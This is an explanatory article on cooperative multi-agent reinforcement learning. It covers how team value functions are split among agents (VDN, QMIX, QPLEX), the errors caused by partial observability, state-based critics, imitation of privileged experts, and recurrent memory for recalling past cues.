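# Memory and communication when an agent's own observations cannot support its value estimate in a cooperative team

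## What is a team value function, and why split it among the agents?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximize a reward they all share. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a traffic signal or a unit in a strategy game. Many methods rely on a *team value function*, which estimates how much reward the team can expect from now on if its members take a given combination of actions. This function becomes hard to work with as the team grows, so researchers often write it as a sum with one term per agent, where each term depends only on what that agent has seen and done. Sometimes an agent has seen too little to compute its term. The usual remedies are to let it remember past observations or to let teammates send it messages.

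### Two players, one score

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, tested their method on several small grid games, including Fetch, which contains every part of the problem. Two players start on one side of a map and fetch items from the other. The team scores 3 points when a player picks up an item and another 5 when that player drops it off near the start. The pair does best by alternating, with one player reaching the pickup point just as the other gets back to the start. Each player sees only four squares ahead and two to each side, so neither can see much of what the other is doing.

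The *state* of the game is everything that matters about it at a given moment: where both players stand, which way they face, and who is carrying an item. Neither player sees the full state. At each step, player i gets an *observation*, which is the contents of its window, and picks an action. Its *local history*, h_i, is everything it has observed and done so far, and the two local histories together are the *joint history*, h. A *policy* is a rule that takes a player's local history and returns its next action. Neither player knows h during play, so player 1 has to act well using only h_1.

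Rewards arrive over time, and the *return* adds them up:

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a drop-off worth 5 points ten steps away adds about 1.74 to the return. The team value Q(h, a) is the expected return when the joint history is h, the team takes the joint action a (one action per agent), and all agents follow given policies afterwards.

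The standard name for this set-up is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the observations, the shared reward, and the probabilities that link them. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) defined the model in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000. They had in mind cases like two robots pushing a box, where exchanging messages takes time away from pushing.

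They also proved that the problem is very hard to solve exactly. For two or more agents and a limited number of steps, deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given total reward is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Even small tasks have many possible policies. By the formula in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026), an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 128 policies for a three-step task and about 2.1 billion for a five-step one. The number of joint policies for two such agents is the square of that. Practical methods therefore learn approximate values from experience.

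### One big learner or many small ones

Q-learning is the usual way to do that. In the simplest case a single agent sees the state s directly and keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one. Suppose the entry is 4, the reward is 3, the best next entry is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 7.5, so the entry moves from 4 to 4.35. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the table converges to the right values. An agent that cannot see the state can use its history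 instead. There are far too many histories for a table, so the agent usually uses a neural network trained to reduce the square of the bracket.

The same method works for a team if we treat the team as one agent, with h as its history and a as its action. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Eight agents with five actions each have 5^8 = 390,625 joint actions, and every update has to find the best one. Adding a ninth agent raises the number to nearly two million. The number of joint histories grows in the same way.

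Sunehag and colleagues saw centralised learning fail even with two players, so size is not the only objection to it. It settled on inefficient policies in which one player was active and the other did very little. They call this the *lazy agent* problem. It arises when one player learns something useful first. The other player's experiments then interfere with the first player and lower the team's reward, so training discourages the second player from experimenting. They give the example of a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. Once one player is the better scorer, a shot by the weaker player does worse on average, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting.

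A similar problem has appeared in teams of language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair in which one agent plans, the other works out the steps, and the only reward is for the final answer. During training, the second agent lost influence until the planner did nearly all the work, and the pair's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 fell from 75.0 to 74.4. The cause is partly different from that in the soccer case, because Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a normalisation term in the training method that favours exchanges with fewer turns.

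The opposite design gives each player its own Q-learner, which takes the team reward as its own and treats the teammate as part of the surroundings. The maximisation is then tiny, because each learner considers only its own player's actions. But in Fetch, player 1 receives 5 points whenever player 2 drops off an item out of sight, and player 1's learner credits whatever player 1 was doing at the time. Sunehag and colleagues call these spurious rewards. The teammate also changes its behaviour as it learns, so the surroundings keep shifting and Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. Sunehag and colleagues cite an older result in which independent Q-learners failed on a game with two agents, three actions each and no state.

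### A sum of individual values

*Value-decomposition networks* (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, keep one estimate for the whole team and build it out of separate parts:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

A network computes each individual value Q_i from only agent i's local history and action. The decomposition uses ≈ because the team value splits exactly in only some tasks. Sunehag and colleagues acknowledged that an agent with too narrow a view might need memory or messages for even the approximation to hold.

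The sum pays off when the agents have to choose. Action a_1 appears in Q_1 and nowhere else, so changing it cannot raise or lower any other term. The largest possible sum is therefore the one in which every term is at its own largest:

max over a of [ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n) ] = max over a_1 of Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + max over a_n of Q_n(h_n, a_n)

After the split, the eight agents with five actions each look up 40 values in total, instead of the 390,625 needed to find the joint maximum. No agent needs to know what the others observe.

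It is less obvious how the terms can come out right when nobody ever reports which agent earned what. VDN has no per-agent reward. It takes the Q-learning error for the team as a whole,

r + γ [ max Q_1(h_1′, a_1′) + … + max Q_n(h_n′, a_n′) ] − [ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n) ],

squares it, and adjusts all the networks at once to make the square smaller. (The next-step values come from an older copy of the networks, which keeps the training target from moving too quickly.) On any single step, every term gets the same push in the same direction. The terms come apart only over many steps, because each has different inputs. Suppose the team earns 5 points when agent 1 drops off an item and nothing otherwise, and agent 2's history gives no hint of which is about to happen. Agent 2's term cannot tell the two cases apart, so it settles on a constant, and agent 1's term has to account for the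 whole difference of 5.

That constant could be anything. Agent 1's term could be 5 and 0 with agent 2's at 0, or 4 and −1 with agent 2's at 1, and the sums would be the same. An individual value is therefore useful for ranking the agent's own actions, but it does not estimate the return that the agent will bring in, so Amato prefers to call it a "utility". In practice, the terms can still be fairly easy to interpret. When Sunehag and colleagues plotted them for a trained pair in Fetch, the two values mostly followed each player's own scoring, and agent 2's spiked just before agent 2 dropped off an item, although the reward had never distinguished between the players.

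This approach is called *centralised training for decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use every agent's history and actions, and even the true state. After training, each agent keeps its own network and acts only on its local history. VDN needs the shared information only to sum the agents' values and compute the error of that sum.

### When separate choices agree with the team's best choice

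The property that makes separate action safe has a name of its own. *Greedy agreement* holds when each agent, by picking the action its own value ranks highest, picks its part of the best joint action:

argmax over a of Q(h, a) = ( argmax over a_1 of Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax over a_n of Q_n(h_n, a_n) )

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) formalised it in *QTRAN* as individual-global-max (IGM). *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles ties by requiring only that every combination of individually best actions be among the best joint actions.

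If the team value is written as a sum of one term per agent, agents who each maximize their own term also maximize the sum. Their actions may not be best under the true team value, but they can be even when the sum is inaccurate. Suppose two agents can each lift or wait, and the team reward is 10 if both lift, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum can match these rewards, because lifting adds 9 if the other agent lifts but only 1 if it waits. The closest sum, if all four combinations count equally, gives 8, 3 and −2. Every value is off by 2, but both agents still choose to lift. Son and colleagues make the general point that an exact sum is sufficient, but not necessary, for the agents' individual best actions to form the team's best joint action.

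*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) uses that slack by replacing the sum with a monotonic function of the individual values, meaning one that never falls when any of them rises (∂Q/∂Q_i ≥ 0). A mixing network with non-negative weights learns this function during training. It could reproduce the 10, 1 and 0 of the lifting game while each agent still chose by its own value.

QMIX, unlike VDN, also feeds the true state into a mixing network. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) found in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that constant or random vectors could work as well as the true state or better.

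### How well the plain sum does

Sunehag and colleagues compared their designs on seven tasks: Fetch and a corridor-passing game on three maps each, plus a game of apples and lemons in which one player's apples are worth ten times the other's. They ran each design ten times per task, for 50,000 episodes. Designs built on the sum, whatever their other features, beat both independent learners and the learner that treated the pair as one agent. A centralised agent that kept the sum performed between these two groups.

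The sum alone did not get rid of lazy agents. On the Fetch map with a single corridor, VDN with a separate network for each player still produced one. Sharing network weights helped because each player then had whatever the other learned, and also giving each player a label for its role solved that map completely. Sharing was a disadvantage in the apples-and-lemons game, where the players' rewards differ so much in size that one network has difficulty fitting both.

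By 2026 the plain sum is mostly used as a baseline. Amato notes that it often performs poorly compared with more sophisticated ways of combining the individual values. Some benchmarks may not require splitting the value. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites results on StarCraft tasks in which PPO, a standard policy-learning method, matched the methods that split the value, using agents with shared parameters trained on the team reward alone.

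## What is missing when an agent has only its own observation?

The case for writing the team value as a sum rests on a short derivation by Sunehag and colleagues. They take two agents and suppose that the team reward is itself a sum, in which each part depends only on what one agent sees and does:

r(s, a) = r_1(o_1, a_1) + r_2(o_2, a_2)

Here o_i is agent i's current observation. A team game can look like this if each player sees the goals it scores but not always those of its teammate. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the team value splits as well:

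Q(s, a) = E[ total of future r_1, given s and a ] + E[ total of future r_2, given s and a ]

Everything so far is exact, but each expected return on the right still depends on the whole state and both actions. Agent 1's reward at this step depends only on o_1 and a_1, while its later rewards depend on what it will see and do later, which agent 2 influences. Suppose agent 1 is carrying an item down the corridor in Fetch, and agent 2 is blocking the way just beyond agent 1's view. Agent 1's expected return is lower than if the corridor were clear, but nothing in o_1 shows that agent 2 is there.

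VDN replaces the first expected return with Q_1(h_1, a_1), but the derivation does not justify that replacement. Sunehag and colleagues expected agent 1's return to depend more strongly on its own observation and action than on agent 2's. If agent 1's own observation and action were not enough, it could store past observations in its recurrent network or receive information from agent 2 over a channel, and then "we could expect the following approximation to be valid". They did not prove this, and they gave no bound on the error and no way to tell how much of it either remedy would remove. A footnote extends the argument to rewards that split across histories instead of observations, but the later rewards still depend on both agents.

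### Four sources of error

Agent 1 has to predict X, the random return from its part of the reward, using only o_1 and a_1. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of X over all situations with the same o_1 and a_1. The remaining error is the variance of X within those situations, and a bigger network or longer training cannot reduce it.

The law of total variance splits this error. Whenever a predictor gains a piece of information, the old variance equals the part that the new information explains plus the average variance that remains. Agent 1 could gain information in three steps: first its own history h_1, then its teammates' histories (which complete the joint history h), then the actions its teammates are taking at this moment. The result is four parts, each averaged over whatever the predictor already knows:

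| Part of the error | Formula | In the example below |
|---|---|---|
| What agent 1's own past would reveal | Var( E[X given h_1, a_1] given o_1, a_1 ) | 16 |
| What teammates have seen | Var( E[X given h, a_1] given h_1, a_1 ) | 4 |
| What teammates are about to do | Var( E[X given h, a] given h, a_1 ) | 1 |
| What nobody has seen | Var( X given h, a ) | 1 |

The example uses X = 4M + 2T + B + U, where each letter is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The numbers are invented to keep the sums easy. M is something agent 1 saw earlier and no longer sees, T is something only its teammate has seen, B is the teammate's current action, and U is the result of a coin toss the game makes after everyone has acted. Each letter has variance 1, and multiplying a letter by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant squared, so the variance of X is 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22.

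With only its current observation, agent 1 can do no better than predict 0, which gives a mean squared error of 22. Remembering M reduces the error to 6, also receiving a message containing T reduces it to 2, and adding advance notice of B reduces it to 1. The remaining 1 is not an error in the team value, because Q(h, a) is itself an average over whatever nobody has seen.

The example is simpler than most tasks because its variables are independent. If the teammate had also seen M, a message could supply it as well as memory could, and the table would attribute the 16 to memory only because memory comes first. Information can also be useless until the agent has some other piece. If X were M × T, an agent that knew only M or only T would still predict 0. The table would then attribute the whole error to what teammates have seen, even though a message containing T would help only an agent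 that remembered M.

The third part of the error disappears when teammates always take their highest-valued actions. Each teammate's history and policy then determine its action, so anyone who knew both would learn nothing more from the action. This part of the error returns during training, when agents usually take some actions at random to explore.

### A poor estimate can still pick the right action

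An agent uses its values only to rank its actions, as Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose agent 1 can go left or right, and going left adds 1 to X regardless of M, T, B and U. Left is the better choice even though agent 1's estimate can be off by as much as 8. More generally, if the value has the form f(o_1, a_1) + g(everything else), the missing information shifts the values of all of agent 1's actions equally, so it doesn't change their ranking.

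The sum can be right even when agent 1's prediction of its own return is wrong. Agent 2's history contains T, which agent 1's lacks, so agent 2's term can include the 2T. VDN allows this because its training does not tie a term to one agent's reward.

Conversely, a small error can ruin the choice. *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) describes a barista who serves coffee or tea to a client without knowing which the client prefers. The barista earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If the two preferences are equally likely, the missing information accounts for a variance of only 1, compared with 22 in the earlier example. But both drinks have an expected reward of 0, while a barista who knew the preference would earn 1 every time. The variance measures how far off the estimate is, but it is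 a poor guide to how much reward the team loses.

### Training with the full state

QMIX's mixing network receives the true state during training, but each agent still acts only on its local history. If two states produce the same local history, the agent's values are the same in both, however it was trained. The state available during training can only influence which function of the history the agent learns.

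QMIX limits even that influence. Suppose the barista is one agent in a QMIX team, with individual values of 0.3 for tea and 0.1 for coffee. When the client wants coffee, the mixing network receives that information and can lower the total for both drinks, but it cannot put coffee above tea because the total must never fall when an individual value rises. Marchesini and colleagues proved more generally that in QMIX and in QPLEX, a later method with more flexible weights, the state changes the values but never changes which joint action is best.

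They call this fortuitous, with some reason, because the best action for a team that sees the state may be a bad one for a team that doesn't. A mixing network that could reorder the actions for each state might have trained the agents towards choices they cannot make without seeing the state. The proof does not extend to weighted QMIX, a variant whose theory assumes that the agents see the full state. When QPLEX uses the state where its theory requires the joint history, it can no longer represent every team value that satisfies greedy agreement.

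This limited role fits the earlier finding that a constant vector can replace the state. When Marchesini and colleagues retuned QMIX and QPLEX with a vector of zeros instead of the state on one StarCraft-style map, QMIX's score fell from 15.8 to 14.7 out of 20 and QPLEX's rose from 16.2 to 18.3, though QPLEX's runs with the true state varied widely.

Some actor-critic methods rely on the state much more heavily. They train a policy, the actor, alongside a separate value estimate, the critic, which is used to evaluate the actor's choices. The critic is needed only during training, so designers often give it the state instead of the history. Baisero and Amato (2021) proved in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that when the actor's policy depends on its history, the value of a state alone is generally ill-defined.

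One of their test tasks illustrates the difficulty. An agent must leave a set of rooms by the good exit, not the bad one, and the colour of a beacon elsewhere identifies the good exit. Suppose the agent stands on the same square of the same layout in two runs, but has visited the beacon only in the first. The state is the same in both runs, but the expected returns differ because the agent will walk to the good exit in the first and will have to guess or go looking for the beacon in the second.

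Averaging over the two, with each history weighted by how often it leads to this state, does not give a well-defined value. The average needs a probability Pr(h | s) over histories of every length, but histories of five steps and six steps belong to different sets, and no single time-independent distribution covers them all. In practice the critic still trains, but its target keeps shifting with the latest batch of data. A separate value for each time step would be well defined, but it would still average over agents that know different things, so it would generally be wrong for each of them.

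Lyu and colleagues worked out an example in Dec-Tiger, a two-player game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Each time the players listen, the team loses 2 points and each player hears which side the tiger is on, correctly 85% of the time. The team gains 20 points if both players open the safe door, and loses 50 if both open the tiger's door or 100 if they open different ones. The players listen twice and then open whichever door seems safer. Once both have heard the tiger on the right, it is there with a probability of about 97%, and Lyu and colleagues put the value of listening again at about 13.9. The value they computed from the state alone is about −16.2 whichever door the tiger is behind, because it averages this promising history with those in which the players heard opposite sounds or had not yet heard anything. Since the two state values are equal, any weighted average of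 them is also about −16.2, not 13.9.

Even when the state-based values are right on average, they can add noise to the training signal and never reduce it. For a barista who knows nothing about the client, tea is worth 0. A critic that sees the state returns +1 for some clients and −1 for others, which averages to 0 but adds variance. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a longer analysis published in 2024, concludes that training history-based policies with a state-based critic is "theoretically incorrect". This approach does little harm in some tasks, such as one Lyu and colleagues mention in which two agents must meet on a grid without seeing each other. The agents can agree on a spot during training, so their past observations hardly matter.

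Giving the critic both the state and the history removes the bias. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, proved that for a single learning agent the state and the actor's own recurrent memory are enough, because the memory determines how the agent will act and the state determines how its surroundings will respond. They tested this on a drone that chases another by camera, with 20 runs for each kind of critic. The new critic learned faster than one with a separate record of the history, but it beat the state-only critic only slightly, in an arena where a wall could hide the target. A better critic improves only the training, so the drone still has to find its target with the camera.

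### Learning from an expert that sees everything

Imitation is another way to use full information during training. An expert that sees the state learns first, and agents with only local histories then learn to copy it. Hong, Jin and Tang (2022) arrived at this method through a criticism of greedy agreement in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

They call an agent's observation *insufficient* if the state can change while the agent's local history stays the same. They call a decomposition *lossy* if, in some state, the agents' individually best actions do not form the best joint action. Their first proposition is that insufficient observation makes lossy decompositions possible. If two states give every agent the same local history, each agent must act the same way in both. When the best joint action differs between the two states, the team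 therefore does not take it in at least one of them.

In the proof, Hong and colleagues also assert that two different states could not in practice share a best joint action. That claim is too strong, because in the left-or-right example the hidden letters change the state but left is still the best action. The proposition needs only one task where the best actions differ, and the barista's task is one. Avoiding a "lossy" policy is a demanding standard, because the team is compared with one that sees everything. A barista who always serves tea has a lossy policy even if no barista with the same information could do better.

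Their second proposition concerns training. Q-learning builds each estimate on the estimate for the next step, so a loss at one step feeds into the steps before it. If the decomposition adds an error e at every step, the total is

e + γe + γ²e + …

which approaches 10e in a long game at γ = 0.9. This assumes that the errors all point the same way, whereas in a real task some may cancel. To stop the build-up, Hong and colleagues let QMIX or a similar method train experts that see the state, and then let students with local histories imitate them, so the loss from missing information enters only once. The imitation follows a procedure called DAgger. The students play, and the experts label each situation the students reach with the action that an expert would take there. Copying only the experts' own games would leave the students unprepared for the situations that their own mistakes lead to.

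Hong and colleagues tested this in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), where each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI. They cut the units' sight range from its usual 9 to 0, so that a unit knew only its own attributes and which actions were available to it. The figures are win rates in per cent:

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines against 8 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
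| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 36.4 | 50.6 |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 33.9 | 70.8 |
| Mixed force of 10 against 12 | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 1.9 | 43.9 |
| Average | 47.8 | 68.9 |

QPLEX improved from 41.0 to 63.1 on average, and a third method, DMIX, from 50.4 to 67.0.

The units had the same information in both columns, so the extra 21 points for QMIX came from better training. A good part of the apparent drop in performance from blindness was therefore due to a failure to learn the best policy for blind units. With 5 Marines against 6, students with no sight did about as well as units trained the ordinary way with a sight range of 9. When the units had their normal sight, imitation did not reliably help, and it hurt performance with 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots.

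The test is also weaker than "zero sight" suggests. A unit can attack only enemies within its shooting range, so the list of available actions can reveal that an enemy is near. More seriously, SMAC battles tend to unfold the same way each time. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that policies given only the agent's identity and the time step did well on a range of SMAC maps and failed completely on only four, including 5 Marines against 6. A 98% win rate without sight is less surprising on a map where a unit may need to know little more than the time. The same paper introduced a more random version of the benchmark, but the randomness did not make the missing information valuable there either. In *AgentMixer*'s (2024) tests, policies that saw the full state of the new version did about as well as policies with partial views.

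Imitation also has weaknesses. Hong and colleagues show that, under their loss function, the student's best value for an action is the share of matching situations in which the expert takes that action. This share doesn't reflect how much better the action is. Suppose action A is better by 1 in 60% of the situations that look alike to the student, and action B is better by 10 in the other 40%. If the expert always takes the better action, the student will prefer A, although B is better by 3.4 on average.

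In *CTDS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the student fits the expert's values instead of its choices. It learns each action's average value over whatever it cannot see, so it would choose B. But the expert's values are still calculated as if it will go on seeing everything, which can distort them badly.

Dec-Tiger shows both effects. An expert that sees the tiger opens the safe door at once and never listens, so a student that copies its choices never learns to listen either. Two such students lose 15 on average even if they always guess the same door. With three steps to play, two players could instead earn about 5.2 by listening twice, after which each opens a door only if its own two sounds agree and otherwise listens again. Averaging the expert's values works better here. Without discounting, listening scores 18 (a reward of −2 now and a sure 20 next), while opening the same door together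 scores −15, so the students listen. Listening is the right choice, although 18 is much too high an estimate of its value.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) formalizes this pitfall for single agents and gives a condition under which imitation works. Roughly, the history must determine the hidden state, as in a game with a known starting position and no randomness. Outside such cases, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found in *To Distill or Decide?* that copying an expert takes less computation than learning without access to the state, but can fail in ways that ordinary reinforcement learning does not.

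In a team, even an agent that sees the whole state may not know its teammates' current actions, which are the third part of the error. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example in which three agents must each name a number so that the three add up to 10. A central expert lets them choose in turn. The first picks 3 or 4 at random, the second always picks 3, and the third sees both choices and makes up the difference, so the expert always succeeds. Students who copy the expert but choose at the same moment succeed only half the time, because the first and third now randomise independently. They would succeed every time if they always played 4, 3 and 3, but copying this expert does not teach them to do so.

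Recent methods therefore restrict the expert. Li and colleagues keep it close to what the students can do on their own. *RAIL* (2026), which has a single student, limits the expert to information that the student can also recover. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the central learner compute half of its next-step values assuming that the less informed local policy will choose the next action. This makes the learner less likely to depend on information that will later be unavailable.

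None of this gives the agents the information they cannot see. In *CESMA*, Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) called the remaining loss the "partial observability problem of decentralization" and gave a condition under which messages remove it. Whenever two situations look the same to an agent but the expert would choose differently, the agent must receive a different message in each. Teammates can meet this condition by sending everything they observe, but they often need to send much less, such as the single bit that tells the barista whether to make coffee or tea.

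## What can memory recover, and how often is it needed?

An agent can remember some information that it saw earlier but cannot see now. In the example with X = 4M + 2T + B + U, remembering M cut agent 1's error from 22 to 6. Memory needs no channel between the agents, and QMIX and QPLEX both include it as standard.

### How a recurrent Q-network works

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and updates the list whenever an observation arrives. The list has a fixed length, so it holds a summary of the history and not the history itself. Write c_t for the hidden state after step t, since h already stands for the history. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, the update has two steps, which Wang, He and Jin (2026) set out in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*:

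c̃_t = tanh( W o_t + U (r_t ⊙ c_{t−1}) + b )

c_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ c_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ c̃_t

The first line computes a candidate for the new state from the observation o_t and the old state c_{t−1}. W, U and b are learned weights, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and tanh maps each result to between −1 and 1. The second line blends the candidate with the old state. The lists r_t and z_t are *gates*, with entries between 0 and 1 that depend on o_t and c_{t−1}. The reset gate r_t sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. The update gate z_t sets how much of the candidate replaces the old state, from almost none where an entry is near 0 to almost all where it is near 1.

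A final layer turns the hidden state into one value per action:

Q_i(h_i, a_i) ≈ w_a · c_t + d_a

Here w_a and d_a are learned weights for action a. Each agent in a team keeps its own hidden state and updates it from its own observations and usually its own past actions. VDN adds up the agents' values as before, and training uses the error of the sum to adjust every agent's output weights and gates. The team reward is therefore the only training signal for what the gates keep.

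Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, built a network of this kind for a single agent playing Atari games. The standard Q-network at the time took the last four screens as input. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one of its layers with an LSTM, an older gated design, and gave the network one screen at a time. In one test, they blanked each screen of Pong with probability one half. The recurrent network still played well, even though a single screen never shows which way the ball is moving. Some of its units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle.

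The recurrent network was an alternative to a stack of past screens, but not clearly a better one. On nine ordinary Atari games, where four screens are enough to work out the state, the two designs did about equally well on average. The recurrent network scored higher in Frostbite (2,875 to 519) but lower in Beam Rider (3,269 to 6,923). It did have an advantage when the observations got worse after training. If both networks learned on normal screens and then played on flickering ones, the recurrent network kept more of its score.

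### A cue outside the training window

To train the gates, the learning algorithm has to trace an error at one step back to what the network stored at earlier steps. Doing this over a whole episode is slow, so most methods trace errors back over a limited number of steps. Hausknecht and Stone picked a random point in a stored episode, set the hidden state to zero, ran the network forward for ten steps, and sent the errors back through only those ten steps.

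The T-maze, a standard test of memory, illustrates the consequences. An agent starts in the first tile of a 20-tile corridor, where a light is green or red with equal chance. When it reaches the far end 19 steps later, it must go up if the light was green and down if it was red. It earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The rest of the corridor looks the same in both cases, so without memory each choice is worth 0.5.

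One entry of the hidden state is enough to solve this. Suppose green produces a candidate of 1 and red a candidate of −1, and the update gate is 0.9 at the light. After green, the entry is 0.9. If the gate then stays at 0.01 and the corridor produces a candidate of 0, the entry shrinks by 1% per step and is still about 0.74 at the far end. Output weights of 0.67 for up and −0.67 for down, each with a constant of 0.5, then give values of about 1 for up and 0 for down. If the gate were 0.5 in the corridor, less than two millionths of the signal would be left at the far end.

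Training has to find the small gate, but with a ten-step window, no error in training depends on whether the network kept the colour of the light. Any window that contains the choice begins after the light has gone, with a hidden state of zero. The network therefore receives identical inputs after green and after red, and the best it can do is value both choices at 0.5. Windows that contain the light end before the choice, and their last target is the estimated value of a later step, which is 0.5 whatever the colour.

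During play, the hidden state does carry over from the start of the episode, so some of the signal may survive by luck, but the output weights have never learned to use it. A longer window solves the problem but takes more computation. Starting every update at the beginning of the episode and carrying the hidden state forward also solves it, because the colour is still available when training reaches the choice. Hausknecht and Stone tried this and got similar scores on their games, but it means training on experiences in order instead of sampling them at random, which Q-learning with neural networks relies on for stability. A third option is to save hidden states along with the experiences, but the saved states go stale because the network keeps changing. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and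 found a better training strategy. Their agent used it to quadruple the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games.

### How much history is enough?

Theoretical work also examines how many recent observations an agent needs to act well. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, cite proofs that a finite window of observations is enough under certain assumptions. One is multi-step decodability, which means that the last few steps determine the state. Another is observability, which means roughly that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations. Old evidence then matters little because new evidence keeps replacing it. The T-maze satisfies neither assumption with a short window, since nothing in the corridor repeats what the light showed.

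Long windows are expensive. With |O| possible observations there are |O|^m windows of length m, so 11 observations and a window of five already give 161,051 cases. Eberhard and colleagues propose a *memory trace* instead, a running average of everything the agent has observed:

v_t = λ v_{t−1} + (1 − λ) o_t

Each observation is a list with a 1 in the position for what the agent saw and 0 elsewhere. The forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old observations fade. The formula is the GRU's blending step with the gate fixed at 1 − λ and the raw observation as the candidate.

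Eberhard and colleagues proved that if λ is rational, two different finite histories never have the same trace, so in principle the trace loses no information. But histories that differ only in the distant past have nearly the same trace. If they share the last m observations, their traces are at most √2 λ^m apart. To give such histories different values, a value function has to change very steeply between two close points, and steep functions take more data to learn.

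Traces and windows are equally efficient up to constant factors when λ is below one half, but traces can be far more efficient when λ is above it, as the proof shows with the T-maze. In a corridor of 20 tiles, the light has a weight of about 0.019 in the final trace when λ = 0.95, compared with about one millionth when λ = 0.5. The complexity of learning the right values grows as |O|^k with a window and at most as k^(|O|−1) with a trace, where k is the length of the corridor and |O| is the number of possible observations. With four possible observations, going from 10 tiles to 20 multiplies the complexity with a window by about a million and the bound for a trace by 8.

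The proofs are about estimating the value of one fixed policy. In an experiment where the agent had to learn its policy, PPO with traces also handled longer corridors than PPO with a stack of past observations. The agent received two traces, one with λ = 0 so that it always had its current observation. Eberhard and colleagues chose the other λ to suit the length of the corridor, which a designer could not do without knowing how long a cue will matter.

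A memory trace is not trained to select what to keep, which raises the question of how much training contributes to a GRU's memory. Wang and colleagues tested this by fixing the recurrent part at random weights and training only the layers around it, which reduced the trainable parameters in one of their agents from about 1.12 million to 0.33 million. The frozen networks recalled cues over hundreds of steps and matched trained ones on most of the single-agent tasks, but did modestly worse on a few. In their frozen linear design, the hidden state is essentially a collection of memory traces that fade at different rates, so it may contain a suitable one by chance. However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with frozen memory failed at tasks that required counting. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains theoretically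 how linear memory can keep track of a hidden state, again for one agent.

### What a team member has to infer

A single agent needs only enough memory to determine the state. A team member also has to work out what its teammates have seen, because their actions depend on it.

Dec-Tiger, where each sound is correct 85% of the time, is small enough to calculate this. Suppose both players follow the three-step plan described earlier, and player 1 has heard the tiger on the right twice, so it is there with a probability of about 97%. From that, player 1 can work out what player 2 has probably heard:

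| What player 2 heard | What player 2 will do | Probability if player 1 remembers both sounds | Probability if player 1 remembers only the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | Open the left door | 70% | 62% |
| One of each | Listen again | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Left twice | Open the right door | 4.4% | 12.8% |

Memory improves player 1's prediction to at most 70%, even when player 1 uses everything it has heard. If player 2 could send its two sounds, player 1 would know exactly what was coming.

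The calculation also depends on player 2's policy. If player 2 acted on its latest sound alone, player 1 should expect it to open the left door 83% of the time. In general, agent i needs a belief over the state and the other agents' histories together:

Pr( s, h_{−i} given h_i and the teammates' policies )

h_{−i} denotes the histories of every agent except i. A single agent has a belief over s alone, and its environment's dynamics stay fixed while it learns. In a team, the policies change throughout training, so the same history can imply a different belief a thousand episodes later.

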